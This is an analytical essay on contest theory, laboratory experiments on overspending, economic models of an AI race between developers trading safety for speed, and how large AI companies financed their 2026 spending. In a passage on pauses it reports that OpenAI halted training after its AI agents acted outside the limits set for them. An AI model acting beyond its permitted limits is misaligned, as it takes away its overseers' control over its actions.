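The experiment also tested unequal endowments. Players with 60 chips spent more than those with 30, but players hardly responded to a rival's endowment. Öncüler and Croson suggest that players may have treated rivals as a source of chance rather than as people making decisions. A simpler explanation is that the predicted response to richer rivals was only about one chip, too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

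Experiments that measure caution directly have produced mixed results. Price and Sheremeta had subjects choose between a sure dollar and various gambles. Those who chose the sure dollar more often bid less in the contest if they received their money round by round, but not if they received it all at the start. Baik and colleagues found no significant link between their measure of risk attitudes and bids. *Loss aversion and rent-seeking* reports that loss-averse subjects spent less than others, though still more than predicted, and that the effect weakened as they repeated the contest.

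### Budgets that should make no difference

In Price and Sheremeta's experiment, subjects who received their money as a lump sum bid 22 per cent more than subjects who received the same amount round by round. Each subject played 30 rounds, of which five, drawn at random, counted for payment. One group received 120 francs (the experiment's tokens) for each round, and the other received 600 at the start, equal to 120 for each of the five paid rounds. Neither group could bid more than 120 in a round.

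One explanation is that subjects treated the lump sum as house money. People often take more risks after a gain, as if gambling with the casino's money instead of their own. Price and Sheremeta draw a parallel with companies that waste large cash reserves. Their experiment supports this parallel only indirectly, since it has no managers or shareholders.

Baik and colleagues found that raising the budget from 90 to 180 tokens increased average bids by half, from 46.4 to 69.5, though 90 was already more than twice the predicted bid. Subjects with 180 tokens bid more than 90 in 29 per cent of cases, so a budget of 90 restricted some subjects. A budget can therefore hold down spending even when it should be too large to matter in theory, because people want to spend more than the theory predicts.

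Raising the budget again, to 540, brought the average bid back down to 45.9. Baik and colleagues attribute the drop to wealth, arguing that subjects with more money cared less about winning the prize. To test the idea, they gave another group the budget of 180 and a separate payment of 360 that subjects could not bid. Bids averaged 46.6, about the same as with the budget of 540.

The extra payment clearly mattered, but risk aversion doesn't readily explain why. If subjects had logarithmic utility and counted only the money from the experiment as wealth, the formula for risk-averse contestants would give bids of about 25, 32 and 37 for the three budgets, so bids should keep rising with the budget. Baik and colleagues construct an example with constant relative risk aversion in which bids rise and then fall, but contestants with such preferences would not bid more than 40 in this contest.

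A lump sum at the start raised bids in Price and Sheremeta's experiment but lowered them in Baik and colleagues' experiment. The designs differed in that the first lump sum replaced the payments for each round, while the second was added to them. Even so, neither the house-money effect nor the wealth effect reliably predicts what a richer contestant will do.

Chowdhury and Moffatt (2016), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, looked for the same pattern in 39 results from 30 studies. They estimate that overspending is greatest when the endowment is about one and a half times the prize, and falls beyond that. However, the downward trend among results with endowments at least as large as the prize is not statistically significant, and they accept that spending may level off instead. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest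 experiments*, reuse the same data to study cultural differences, so their analysis is not an independent check.

### More rivals and more mistakes

Lim and colleagues found that contestants spent almost as much in larger groups as in smaller ones, although in theory each should spend less as the number of contestants grows. Contestants spent an average of 331 tokens each in groups of two, 300 in groups of four and 326 in groups of nine, so total spending rose almost in proportion to group size. Groups of nine together spent an average of about $29 on a prize worth $10. Chowdhury and Moffatt also find that overspending grows with the number of contestants.

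Lim and colleagues explain their results with a model of mistakes called quantal response equilibrium. In this model, people choose better-paying options more often than worse ones, but not every time. The probability of choosing a given amount x is proportional to

e^(λu(x)),

where u(x) is its expected payoff and λ measures how precisely people respond to payoffs. If λ is very large, they nearly always choose the best amount. If λ is zero, they choose at random, and average spending is half the endowment, or 600 tokens.

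Mistakes raise average spending here because the best amount is near the bottom of the range. A contestant who should spend 99 tokens can spend at most 99 too little but as much as 1,101 too much. A smaller endowment limits how much a contestant can overspend, which would explain why a budget of 90 reduced spending in Baik and colleagues' experiment. The model doesn't explain why a budget of 540 also reduced it.

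Subjects in larger groups also responded less precisely to payoffs. When subjects in groups of two changed their spending, they moved towards the better choice 65 per cent of the time. In groups of nine the figure was 49 per cent, about what chance would produce. Given the others' spending, a subject in a group of nine would have earned most by spending nothing.

Subjects played only ten rounds, and there was weak evidence that spending in groups of nine was falling. Spending also fell over Price and Sheremeta's 30 rounds but was still above the prediction at the end. Experience reduces overspending slowly, at least when subjects receive new money each round.

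### Pleasure in winning and overconfidence

Some people will pay to win even when there is no prize. At the end of their experiment, Price and Sheremeta held a contest for a prize of zero francs. Almost half of the subjects bid something, and a fifth bid more than 30 francs, or 50 cents. Subjects who bid more in this contest had also tended to bid more when there was a prize.

Pleasure in winning can't easily explain the whole excess, though. If winning is worth an extra g tokens to each contestant, the lottery formula applies to a prize of V + g. To produce the spending that Lim and colleagues observed, g would have to be about 320 tokens in groups of two, 600 in groups of four and 2,300 in groups of nine. Winning seems unlikely to be about seven times as satisfying against eight rivals as against one, even if it is more satisfying.

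Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study contestants who overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome. They show that overconfidence increases spending when it is moderate relative to the number of contestants, and can push total spending above the value of the prize. More extreme overconfidence reduces spending.

In a simple version, each contestant believes that its own dollars count double. For a prize of 100, nine such contestants spend 144 in total, compared with 89 if they judge the odds correctly. Four spend 96 instead of 75, but two spend 44 instead of 50 because each thinks it has a comfortable lead. This overconfidence therefore fits the pattern in larger groups but not the overspending between two rivals. It would also weaken the usual limits on entry, since Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that overconfidence always increases the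 number of contestants who enter.

### Small stakes and student subjects

The prize was worth $2 in Price and Sheremeta's experiment, £5.40 in Baik and colleagues' and $10 in Lim and colleagues'. Risk aversion should hardly matter for prizes this small. If contestants have logarithmic utility and wealth of $10,000, risk aversion lowers the ceiling on total spending for a $10 prize by only 0.05%. If cautious subjects still spend noticeably less, the cause may be loss aversion. These experiments therefore can't show whether risk aversion would sharply reduce spending on a prize several times larger than the contestants' wealth.

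The budgets also differed from those of firms and states. Subjects spent the experimenters' money and received more for the next round however much they had lost. They could not borrow, go bankrupt or lose the support of investors. A company that regularly paid three times what its prizes were worth would eventually run out of money, unless its backers kept providing more.

Organisations may also make fewer mistakes than individuals. Price and Sheremeta cite an experiment by Sheremeta and Jingjing Zhang in which groups bid less than individuals. A board or a cabinet might overspend less for the same reason, though groups of students bidding for a few dollars are only a rough comparison.

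The experiments are more informative about the theory's assumptions. They show that people who know the rules, the prize and the number of rivals don't settle on the predicted spending, even after many rounds. Contestants outside the laboratory rarely know this much, so competition alone may not keep their total spending below the value of the prize.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether risk preferences affect how people race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each participant chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a one-in-five chance of being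 the last. The participant who had gone further won 100 tokens, and if they tied, they split the prize.

Unsafe choices also paid 1.4 tokens more per round than Safe ones, whatever the rival did. But they carried the risk of a setback, in which a participant lost everything they had earned in the race. Only participants who won or tied could suffer one. For those who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved that risk.

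Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and their results supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their risk preferences, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices.

The rules may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. A participant whose rival always chooses Safe can win the whole prize, instead of half, with a single Unsafe choice. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, that choice carries a setback risk of at most 10 per cent, even in the most dangerous version.

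The rival's last move was the best predictor of Unsafe choices. Participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan this analysis in advance, and they caution that it does not prove cause and effect.

The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices is weaker than the title suggests. When both participants had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, being further behind was associated with a slightly lower estimated chance of choosing Unsafe again.

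Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as a fear of falling behind, but the payoffs alone could produce it. Participants who expect to lose have no setback to fear, so they might as well collect the extra 1.4 tokens per round. The experiment can't show whether a limited budget would slow a race, because the faster option costs no money and pays more.

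## Money and risk in models of the AI race, 2016 to 2026

In most formal models of the AI race, as in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, developers (companies or states) go faster by accepting more danger, and the extra speed costs them no money. Several of the models have no budgets. Others give developers a limited stock of chips, staff or money, so a newcomer's effect depends partly on whether it brings its own resources or takes some from its rivals.

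### Paying for speed with safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of the AI race in 2016. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), each developer in the model has a fixed capability and chooses how much safety to add. Safety slows the developer down, so its performance equals its capability minus its safety. The developer with the highest performance wins, and the more safety it has chosen, the less likely its technology is to cause a disaster. A developer that loses gives up nothing by having cut safety, because only the winner's technology can do harm.

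Suppose that developers know each other's capabilities, that each gains only if it wins and avoids a disaster, and that full safety lowers performance by one unit. The leader then chooses a level of safety equal to its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, because with any more safety the runner-up could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. If capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and one, the best of n developers leads the second-best by 1/(n + 1) on average. The average chance of disaster is therefore 67 per cent with two developers and 83 per cent with five.

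Money could matter here only by changing the lead. A grant that raised every developer's capability by the same amount would have no effect, while support for the leader alone would make the race safer.

Emery and colleagues model two developers and relax the rule that the best performer always wins, so a lead in performance only improves the odds of winning. They find that races in which a lead improves the odds more are at least as dangerous in most cases, because developers then gain more by cutting corners. They also find that telling developers about each other's capabilities can reduce or increase the danger, because developers compete less when they learn that they are far apart and more when they learn that they are close.

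### The price of compute

Money becomes a factor in the race once developers have to buy compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager studied compute prices and safety subsidies in 2023, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

In a lottery contest, a higher price, like interest on borrowed money, reduces how much contestants get but not the total they pay. If the price of compute doubles, they buy half as much. The same is true if budgets bind, because each contestant spends its whole budget at either price.

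Expensive compute therefore slows a race even when it doesn't reduce spending. But developers also need compute for safety research, so a higher price can slow the race without making it safer. The effect on safety depends on whether developers cut back more on speed or on safety research.

### A fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes an existential catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

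Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model increased competition by dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms. Total spending can't rise, but total speed can, because firms move resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner on average, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

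Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes a catastrophe less likely below the same critical number, because firms can spend more on safety, but more likely above it.

The formulas below come from a small illustrative model with the same ingredients, not from the paper, and they show how one cutoff can govern both results. Suppose that n developers each have resources B per year and put a share s of them into speed. Each reaches AGI at a rate of Bs per year, so a lone developer with B = 0.5 and s = 0.2 would take ten years on average. When a developer arrives, the chance of catastrophe equals the share it has put into speed. A safe arrival is worth V to the winner and nothing to the others, a catastrophe costs every developer L, and all of them discount the future at a rate δ. If its rivals choose s, a developer that chooses sᵢ has an expected payoff of

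U = [B·sᵢ·(V − (V + L)sᵢ) − (n − 1)·B·s²·L] / [δ + B·sᵢ + (n − 1)·B·s].

The first part of the numerator is what the developer expects from arriving first, and the second is what it expects to lose if a rival does. Setting the derivative with respect to sᵢ to zero, and treating all developers as alike, gives

V − 2(V + L)s = U, or s = (V − U)/(2(V + L)).

A developer puts less into speed when it has better prospects from continuing the race, because an arrival ends the race and those prospects with it.

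Extra resources bring the outcome forward. If developers expect to gain, an earlier outcome is worth more to them, so U rises and s falls. If they expect to lose, an earlier loss is worse, so U falls and s rises. The switch comes where U is zero, which happens when

n = 2 + V/L.

If each developer would lose as much in a catastrophe as the prize is worth, the critical number of developers is three. If each would lose a quarter as much, the critical number is six. When the prize (V) and the loss (L) are both 100 and the discount rate is 10 per cent, raising each developer's resources from 0.1 to 1 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 24 to 21 per cent with two developers. With three, the chance stays at 25 per cent, and with ten it rises from 29 to 31 per cent.

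The example also reproduces Dziuda's explanation. When five developers have resources of 0.5 each, they put 28 per cent into speed, and each expects to lose about 12. A developer that dropped out while the others carried on would expect to lose about 24.

Risk aversion makes developers put less into speed in this model, but it does not stop the race. Each developer ends up with the prize, nothing or the loss, and risk aversion gives the loss more weight relative to the prize, exactly as a larger L would. If that weight doubles, the five developers put 20 per cent into speed instead of 28, and the critical number falls from 3 to 2.5. Three developers, who would otherwise break even, then expect to be worse off but still race.

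Limits on computing power can therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety.

### Compute of one's own

Gan makes the opposite assumption about resources. Each laboratory has its own compute, which doubles every six months regardless of how many rivals the laboratory has. The laboratory chooses what share to use for research that makes its AI more capable. Safety gets a fixed 5 per cent and customers get the rest, but the laboratories' payoffs don't include revenue from customers. Research costs no money in this model, and a laboratory gains nothing by using the compute for customers instead.

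The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. One laboratory wins a commercial prize, and the earlier a laboratory finishes, the better its odds of winning. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain.

A laboratory slows down only if another month of delay removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the takeoff period. For n laboratories, the hazard reduction they require for another month is

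nδ + κ(n − 1)π,

where δ is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. The first term grows with n because each laboratory counts only its own share, one nth, of the hazard its speed adds. The second grows because there are more rivals from whom to take the prize. With three laboratories, Gan's figures are δ = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, so they require a reduction of about 8.3 per cent. A common rule that set one pace for all three would need only 0.25 per cent to justify the delay.

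| Laboratories | Hazard reduction required per month of delay | Share of compute for research | Length of takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months |

The 50 per cent figure for three laboratories is an assumption, because Gan chose κ to produce it. The other rows depend on it and are not forecasts. Without a prize for speed, the three laboratories would put only 0.33 per cent of their compute into research, so the race accounts for nearly all of the research in this calibration.

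With four laboratories in Gan's model, research reaches 95 per cent of compute, the most that the fixed safety share allows, and the limit on compute binds. In a lottery contest with separate budgets, by contrast, the budgets stop binding as the field grows, because unspent money keeps its value and each contestant spends less when more rivals enter. In Gan's model, the only gain from holding compute back is a lower risk of catastrophe, and each laboratory takes less of that risk into account as the field grows.

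The laboratories maximise expected value. Gan notes that attitudes to risk would also affect effort, and that whether they raise or lower it depends on liability, as Skaperdas and Gan found.

### Racing without a financial limit

Two papers from 2026 model the race without budgets. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms, each of which advances at the same fixed speed until it chooses to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and its risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Development costs nothing, so each firm decides only when to stop.

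If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues once the disaster rate reaches the percentage rate at which its profit would grow if it alone kept advancing. At that point, if one firm stopped, the other would stop too, so either can stop without fear of falling behind.

Suppose the firms compete for shares of a fixed revenue, and a year's lead multiplies a firm's odds by about 1.8. When two firms are level, one that pulls ahead gains revenue at a rate of 30 per cent a year. They may therefore race until the disaster rate is 30 per cent a year, although progress in step leaves each with the same half of the revenue. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more firms. In this example, the limit is

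0.6 × (n − 1)/n,

or 40 per cent a year for three firms and 54 per cent for ten. The factor (n − 1)/n is the dissipation rate in the lottery contest, and here too most of the increase comes from the first few rivals.

Fudenberg and Koh stress that excessive risk-taking arises in their model even though the firms are patient and risk-neutral. Risk aversion would lower the disaster rate that firms tolerate, but they would still accept some risk. If each firm's utility is the square root of its revenue, and zero after a disaster, revenue growing at 30 per cent a year raises utility at only 15 per cent a year, so two such firms stop by the time the disaster rate reaches 15 per cent a year. The one related paper they single out in which AI firms differ in risk aversion, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), doesn't model competition.

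Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) allows firms to resume after stopping. Each of two firms chooses a speed from zero to a common maximum, again at no direct cost, while safety improves at its own constant rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of safety. If the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or sustain a slower pace without an agreement. If the risk is high, they can still sustain the slower pace, but racing is no longer an equilibrium.

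Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 25 per cent, while safety improves at half the maximum speed of development. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows only 2.5 percentage points a year faster than if both keep pace with safety. If racing carries a disaster rate above 2.5 per cent a year, both firms would do better at the slower pace, but racing may remain an equilibrium, and no budget limit forces them to slow down.

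David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AGI as an investment that a developer can make now or later. Uncertainty usually makes waiting worthwhile. Tan finds a "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money doing so.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose either of two developers can secure first place by investing 20. Success brings the winner 100, but there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs both of them 150. A developer that goes ahead expects

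0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 − 20 = −20.

If neither developer invested, both would get zero. But a developer that waits while its rival invests expects to lose 60, and investing too would leave it 40 better off. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 60 whether it waits or invests, so it doesn't affect the choice.

A limit on money could stop this race even if it affected only one developer. If one developer can't raise 20, the other has no rival to beat and would lose 20 by going ahead. Liability works in a similar way, because a payment that falls only on the developer that deploys counts against deploying. In this example, an expected payment of more than 40 would make each developer prefer to wait. Tan likewise concludes that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment, even when the risk is existential.

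### Newcomers with and without their own resources

Results in the small model of speed and safety depend heavily on whether budgets are pooled or separate. In the next table, the developers either share a pool of 1 or have 0.5 each, so the two cases are the same when there are two developers. The prize, the loss and the discount rate are unchanged.

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe, pooled | Average wait for AGI, pooled | Chance of catastrophe, separate | Average wait for AGI, separate |
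|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 4.5 years | 22% | 4.5 years |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 25% | 2.7 years |
| 5 | 27% | 3.7 years | 28% | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 29% | 3.4 years | 31% | 0.7 years |

Going from two developers to ten raises racing intensity by about a third if they share a pool of resources, and almost sevenfold if each brings its own. The chance of catastrophe hardly differs between the two cases, because it depends only on how developers divide their resources between safety and other work. If it depended on the amount of safety work, a shared pool would make entry more dangerous than separate resources would, because ten developers with a tenth of the pool each could do little safety work.

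Gan's model gives a similar contrast. A laboratory's progress depends on its research share multiplied by its compute, so halving either one slows it equally. Six laboratories, each with its own compute, would finish the takeoff period in 14.6 months. If the six had to divide the compute of three, they would need 18.3 months even at the maximum research share, slightly longer than three laboratories take at a 50 per cent share.

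Whether a newcomer makes the others more reckless depends more on how the total hazard changes with the number of laboratories. In Gan's main version, the total hazard at a given research share is the same for any number of laboratories. In another version, each laboratory adds a fixed hazard of its own. The reduction in risk that laboratories require to accept a month's delay is then about 7.5 per cent with two laboratories, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so a fourth or fifth laboratory can lead the others to slow down. Total risk still rises with each added laboratory in Gan's calculations, which go up to five, because more laboratories could cause a catastrophe.

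A year before the joint paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, Polborn (2025) went further in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* and found that additional players reduce recklessness. In that model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. They all choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. The main danger comes from going from one player to two. Gan's second version suggests one reason further entry could help: each laboratory's chance of winning the prize shrinks as the field grows, while it still has its whole business to lose.

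## How AI developers pay for the race and how much risk they accept, 2022 to 2026

New developers speed up a race much more if they bring their own resources than if they share a fixed pool, so the source of their money matters. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend the most on AI data centres, and they fund most of that spending from older businesses such as advertising, retail and software. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the GPT and Claude models, have no older business to draw on and depend on customers, investors and suppliers. By late 2026, the two groups were competing for money from the same lenders and shareholders.

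### Earnings from older businesses

The four large companies spent roughly $150 billion on capital projects in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about $250 billion in 2024. They forecast between $720 billion and $740 billion for 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

The table compares their forecasts with their free cash flow, which is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending.

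| Company | 2026 capital spending, forecast in January | Same, forecast in October | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$42.4 billion (year to September) |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion (third quarter) |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion (third quarter) |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | positive (third quarter) |

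In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported negative free cash flow for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Meta reported negative free cash flow of $2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). Over twelve months, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell by 70 per cent to $62 billion.

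Cash from operations still covers most capital spending. Amazon (2026) reports $168.3 billion of cash from operations in the year to September, about 80 per cent of its capital spending. Alphabet's cash from operations covered 82 per cent in the third quarter, and more than half of the shortfall was due to its payment of an old $5.2 billion European fine.

The gap between spending and cash from operations will probably widen. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Bank of America forecasts that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). On those figures, cash from operations would still cover about 86 per cent of the spending.

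### Lenders, shareholders and suppliers

AI-related borrowing in 2026 had passed $500 billion by early December, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. The largest cloud companies accounted for $279 billion of it, more than two and a half times what they raised from bonds in all of 2025. Totals vary with the companies and kinds of debt included, and Asianet Newsable's *The $182B AI Financing Hangover* (2026) gives $182 billion for big technology companies by mid-November. According to *Tech-Anleihen* (2026), Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to issue $420 billion of bonds in 2027.

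Much of the newer borrowing is by separate companies that each own a data centre and lease it to a technology company. Meta, for instance, owns 20 per cent of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It is putting in about $8 billion and starts paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Such commitments can far exceed a year's capital spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and had another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and similar obligations. The total equals more than five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate, though some of the purchases are for energy and for chips that Alphabet sells to others.

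OpenAI and Anthropic have funded their growth mainly by selling equity to outside investors. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese group SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic raised $13 billion that September at a valuation of $183 billion. By April 2026 it was considering another round at a valuation of more than $900 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). By December it had published a prospectus for a public share sale.

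Suppliers also use their credit to support AI developers. Broadcom, which designs AI chips, has promised to back Anthropic's leases of its chips and equipment. This lets Anthropic use more equipment than its own credit would support, and shifts part of the risk to Broadcom. Investors have noticed this risk, since Broadcom's bonds pay the largest premium over safe debt among five big chipmakers. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lessor could create conflicts of interest.

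### Whether money is the limit

Negative free cash flow is weak evidence that a company has reached its budget limit, because it can use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). That would cover shortfalls like the third quarter's for about seven years. Alphabet also raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares that quarter, which together were four and a half times the shortfall.

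Amazon's accounts show that its earnings, at least, do not cap its capital spending. In the year to September 2025, its operations produced $14.8 billion more cash than it spent on capital projects. Over the next year, its cash from operations rose by $37.6 billion. Those two amounts together could have covered a $52.4 billion increase in capital spending, but the actual increase was $94.8 billion.

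When investors worry about a borrower, they demand a larger spread, the extra interest over a safe bond. Spreads on AI debt widened by very different amounts in the three months to early December 2026.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | 5.57 |

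The change hardly matters to the four largest companies. Paying another 0.15 percentage points of interest on all $279 billion of bonds that cloud companies issued that year would cost them about $420 million a year, while Alphabet alone made a profit of $26 billion in the third quarter.

CoreWeave, which owns data centres and rents out computing power, faces a financial limit. Its unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5 per cent, and it said in November that it planned to avoid more unsecured borrowing at such rates through 2027. But it still expected to borrow at 7 to 7.5 per cent against its Nvidia chips, with the loan covering more than 90 per cent of the spending it was for. Lenders are thus still willing to finance equipment they can seize and sell. Oracle, a software and cloud company, also pays more to borrow because its debts are large compared with the cash it generates.

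Meta's board has described a financial limit in advance. In May 2026, managers gave the board forecasts showing that the company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn. In an October filing, a committee of directors said it wanted to raise money "before competitors saturate various funding options" (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). The committee named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies whose fundraising had made raising capital harder. It also wrote that Meta had enough capital for its current needs.

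The committee's worry is, in effect, that competitors will use up a shared pool of investors' money. That pool does not seem close to running out, because borrowing should then have become much more expensive for everyone, and the four largest companies pay only slightly more. Rather, too few investors seem to want still more AI debt. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reports that in September buyers were cautious about AI companies' bonds but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms. AI issuers then paid a spread of about 1.15 percentage points, compared with 0.78 for highly rated companies as a whole.

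Matt Brill, who manages corporate bonds at the asset manager Invesco, thinks that credit may come to determine the pace of AI (Brill, 2026, in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*). If so, the effect will probably be delayed. After the American midterm elections in November, bond investors expected Congress to restrict AI investment, and the yield on one data-centre bond rose to 13 per cent, from 9.875 per cent when it was sold in July. But *AI debt faces pressure as Democrats prepare to take over Congress* (The Standard, 2026) reports that investors saw little risk of an immediate pullback on projects already under construction, though they were less sure about 2028 and later.

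Money has already been decisive for small developers. Adept, an American start-up that trained its own large models, announced in June 2024 that several founders were leaving for Amazon. It said that continuing with its original plan would have required a lot of attention to fundraising. Its withdrawal fits the contest models in which poorer contestants drop out and richer ones continue, and it removed very little money from the race.

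### Chips, memory, power and pauses

Microsoft was the only one of the four large companies with positive free cash flow, and the only one to lower its spending forecast in October. It cut $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. If money were the main limit, one would expect the companies that were burning cash to make the cuts.

Other inputs were also scarce. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) describes continuing shortages of advanced chips and of electricity for data centres. Samsung, a large maker of memory chips, said in April that the gap between supply and demand for AI memory would widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Delays to power lines have pushed the opening of one Chicago data centre into 2028, and the credit-rating company S&P downgraded its owner's bonds as a result.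 In that case a physical shortage led to the financial trouble, so worse borrowing terms are not always the original cause of a delay.

Shortages can raise spending while slowing the work. When Meta raised its spending forecast in April, it attributed part of the increase to more expensive components. As in contests where everyone's purchases push up costs, much of the extra money goes to suppliers such as Samsung, whose profit margin reached a record 72 per cent.

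Safety concerns also interrupted some work. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it paused training of its most capable models again in September. Both pauses came after its AI agents acted outside the limits set for them. Neither pause was due to a shortage of money, and they probably saved little, since a company that leases chips keeps paying rent while the chips are idle.

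A developer can have enough money and still lack computing power, as Chinese companies show most clearly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but that the American embargo on advanced chips was. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, spent less on capital projects in 2025 than it had planned, which its executives attributed to the supply of chips. American rules forbid selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but do not stop those companies from using them remotely.

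DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million in rented computing time. This figure leaves out earlier research and staff, so it understates the cost of joining the race. DeepSeek's low spending is also a poor guide to how much risk it accepts, because it could not legally buy the chips that American companies spend the most on.

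### The prize that the spending implies

The lottery contest offers a way to work back from spending to the prize. Suppose the four large companies are equal, indifferent to risk and free to spend as much as they like. In April their forecasts for 2026 added up to as much as $725 billion. With four contestants, X = 3V/4, so

V = (4/3) × $725 billion ≈ $967 billion.

The implied prize is about $970 billion a year. Each company spends about $181 billion for a one-in-four chance at it and expects a profit of about $60 billion. The prize is an annual figure only because the spending is measured annually. If the companies spent at this rate for five years on a single race, the prize would have to be worth about $4.8 trillion.

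Nearly a trillion dollars a year is a lot of profit. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, hopes its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, will reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years, and costs would take much of that. However, the prize can include existing profits that a company would keep by winning, as well as new ones. Google took in $82 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, or about $330 billion at an annual rate. If Alphabet believes a rival with better AI could take much of this business, protecting it is part of the prize.

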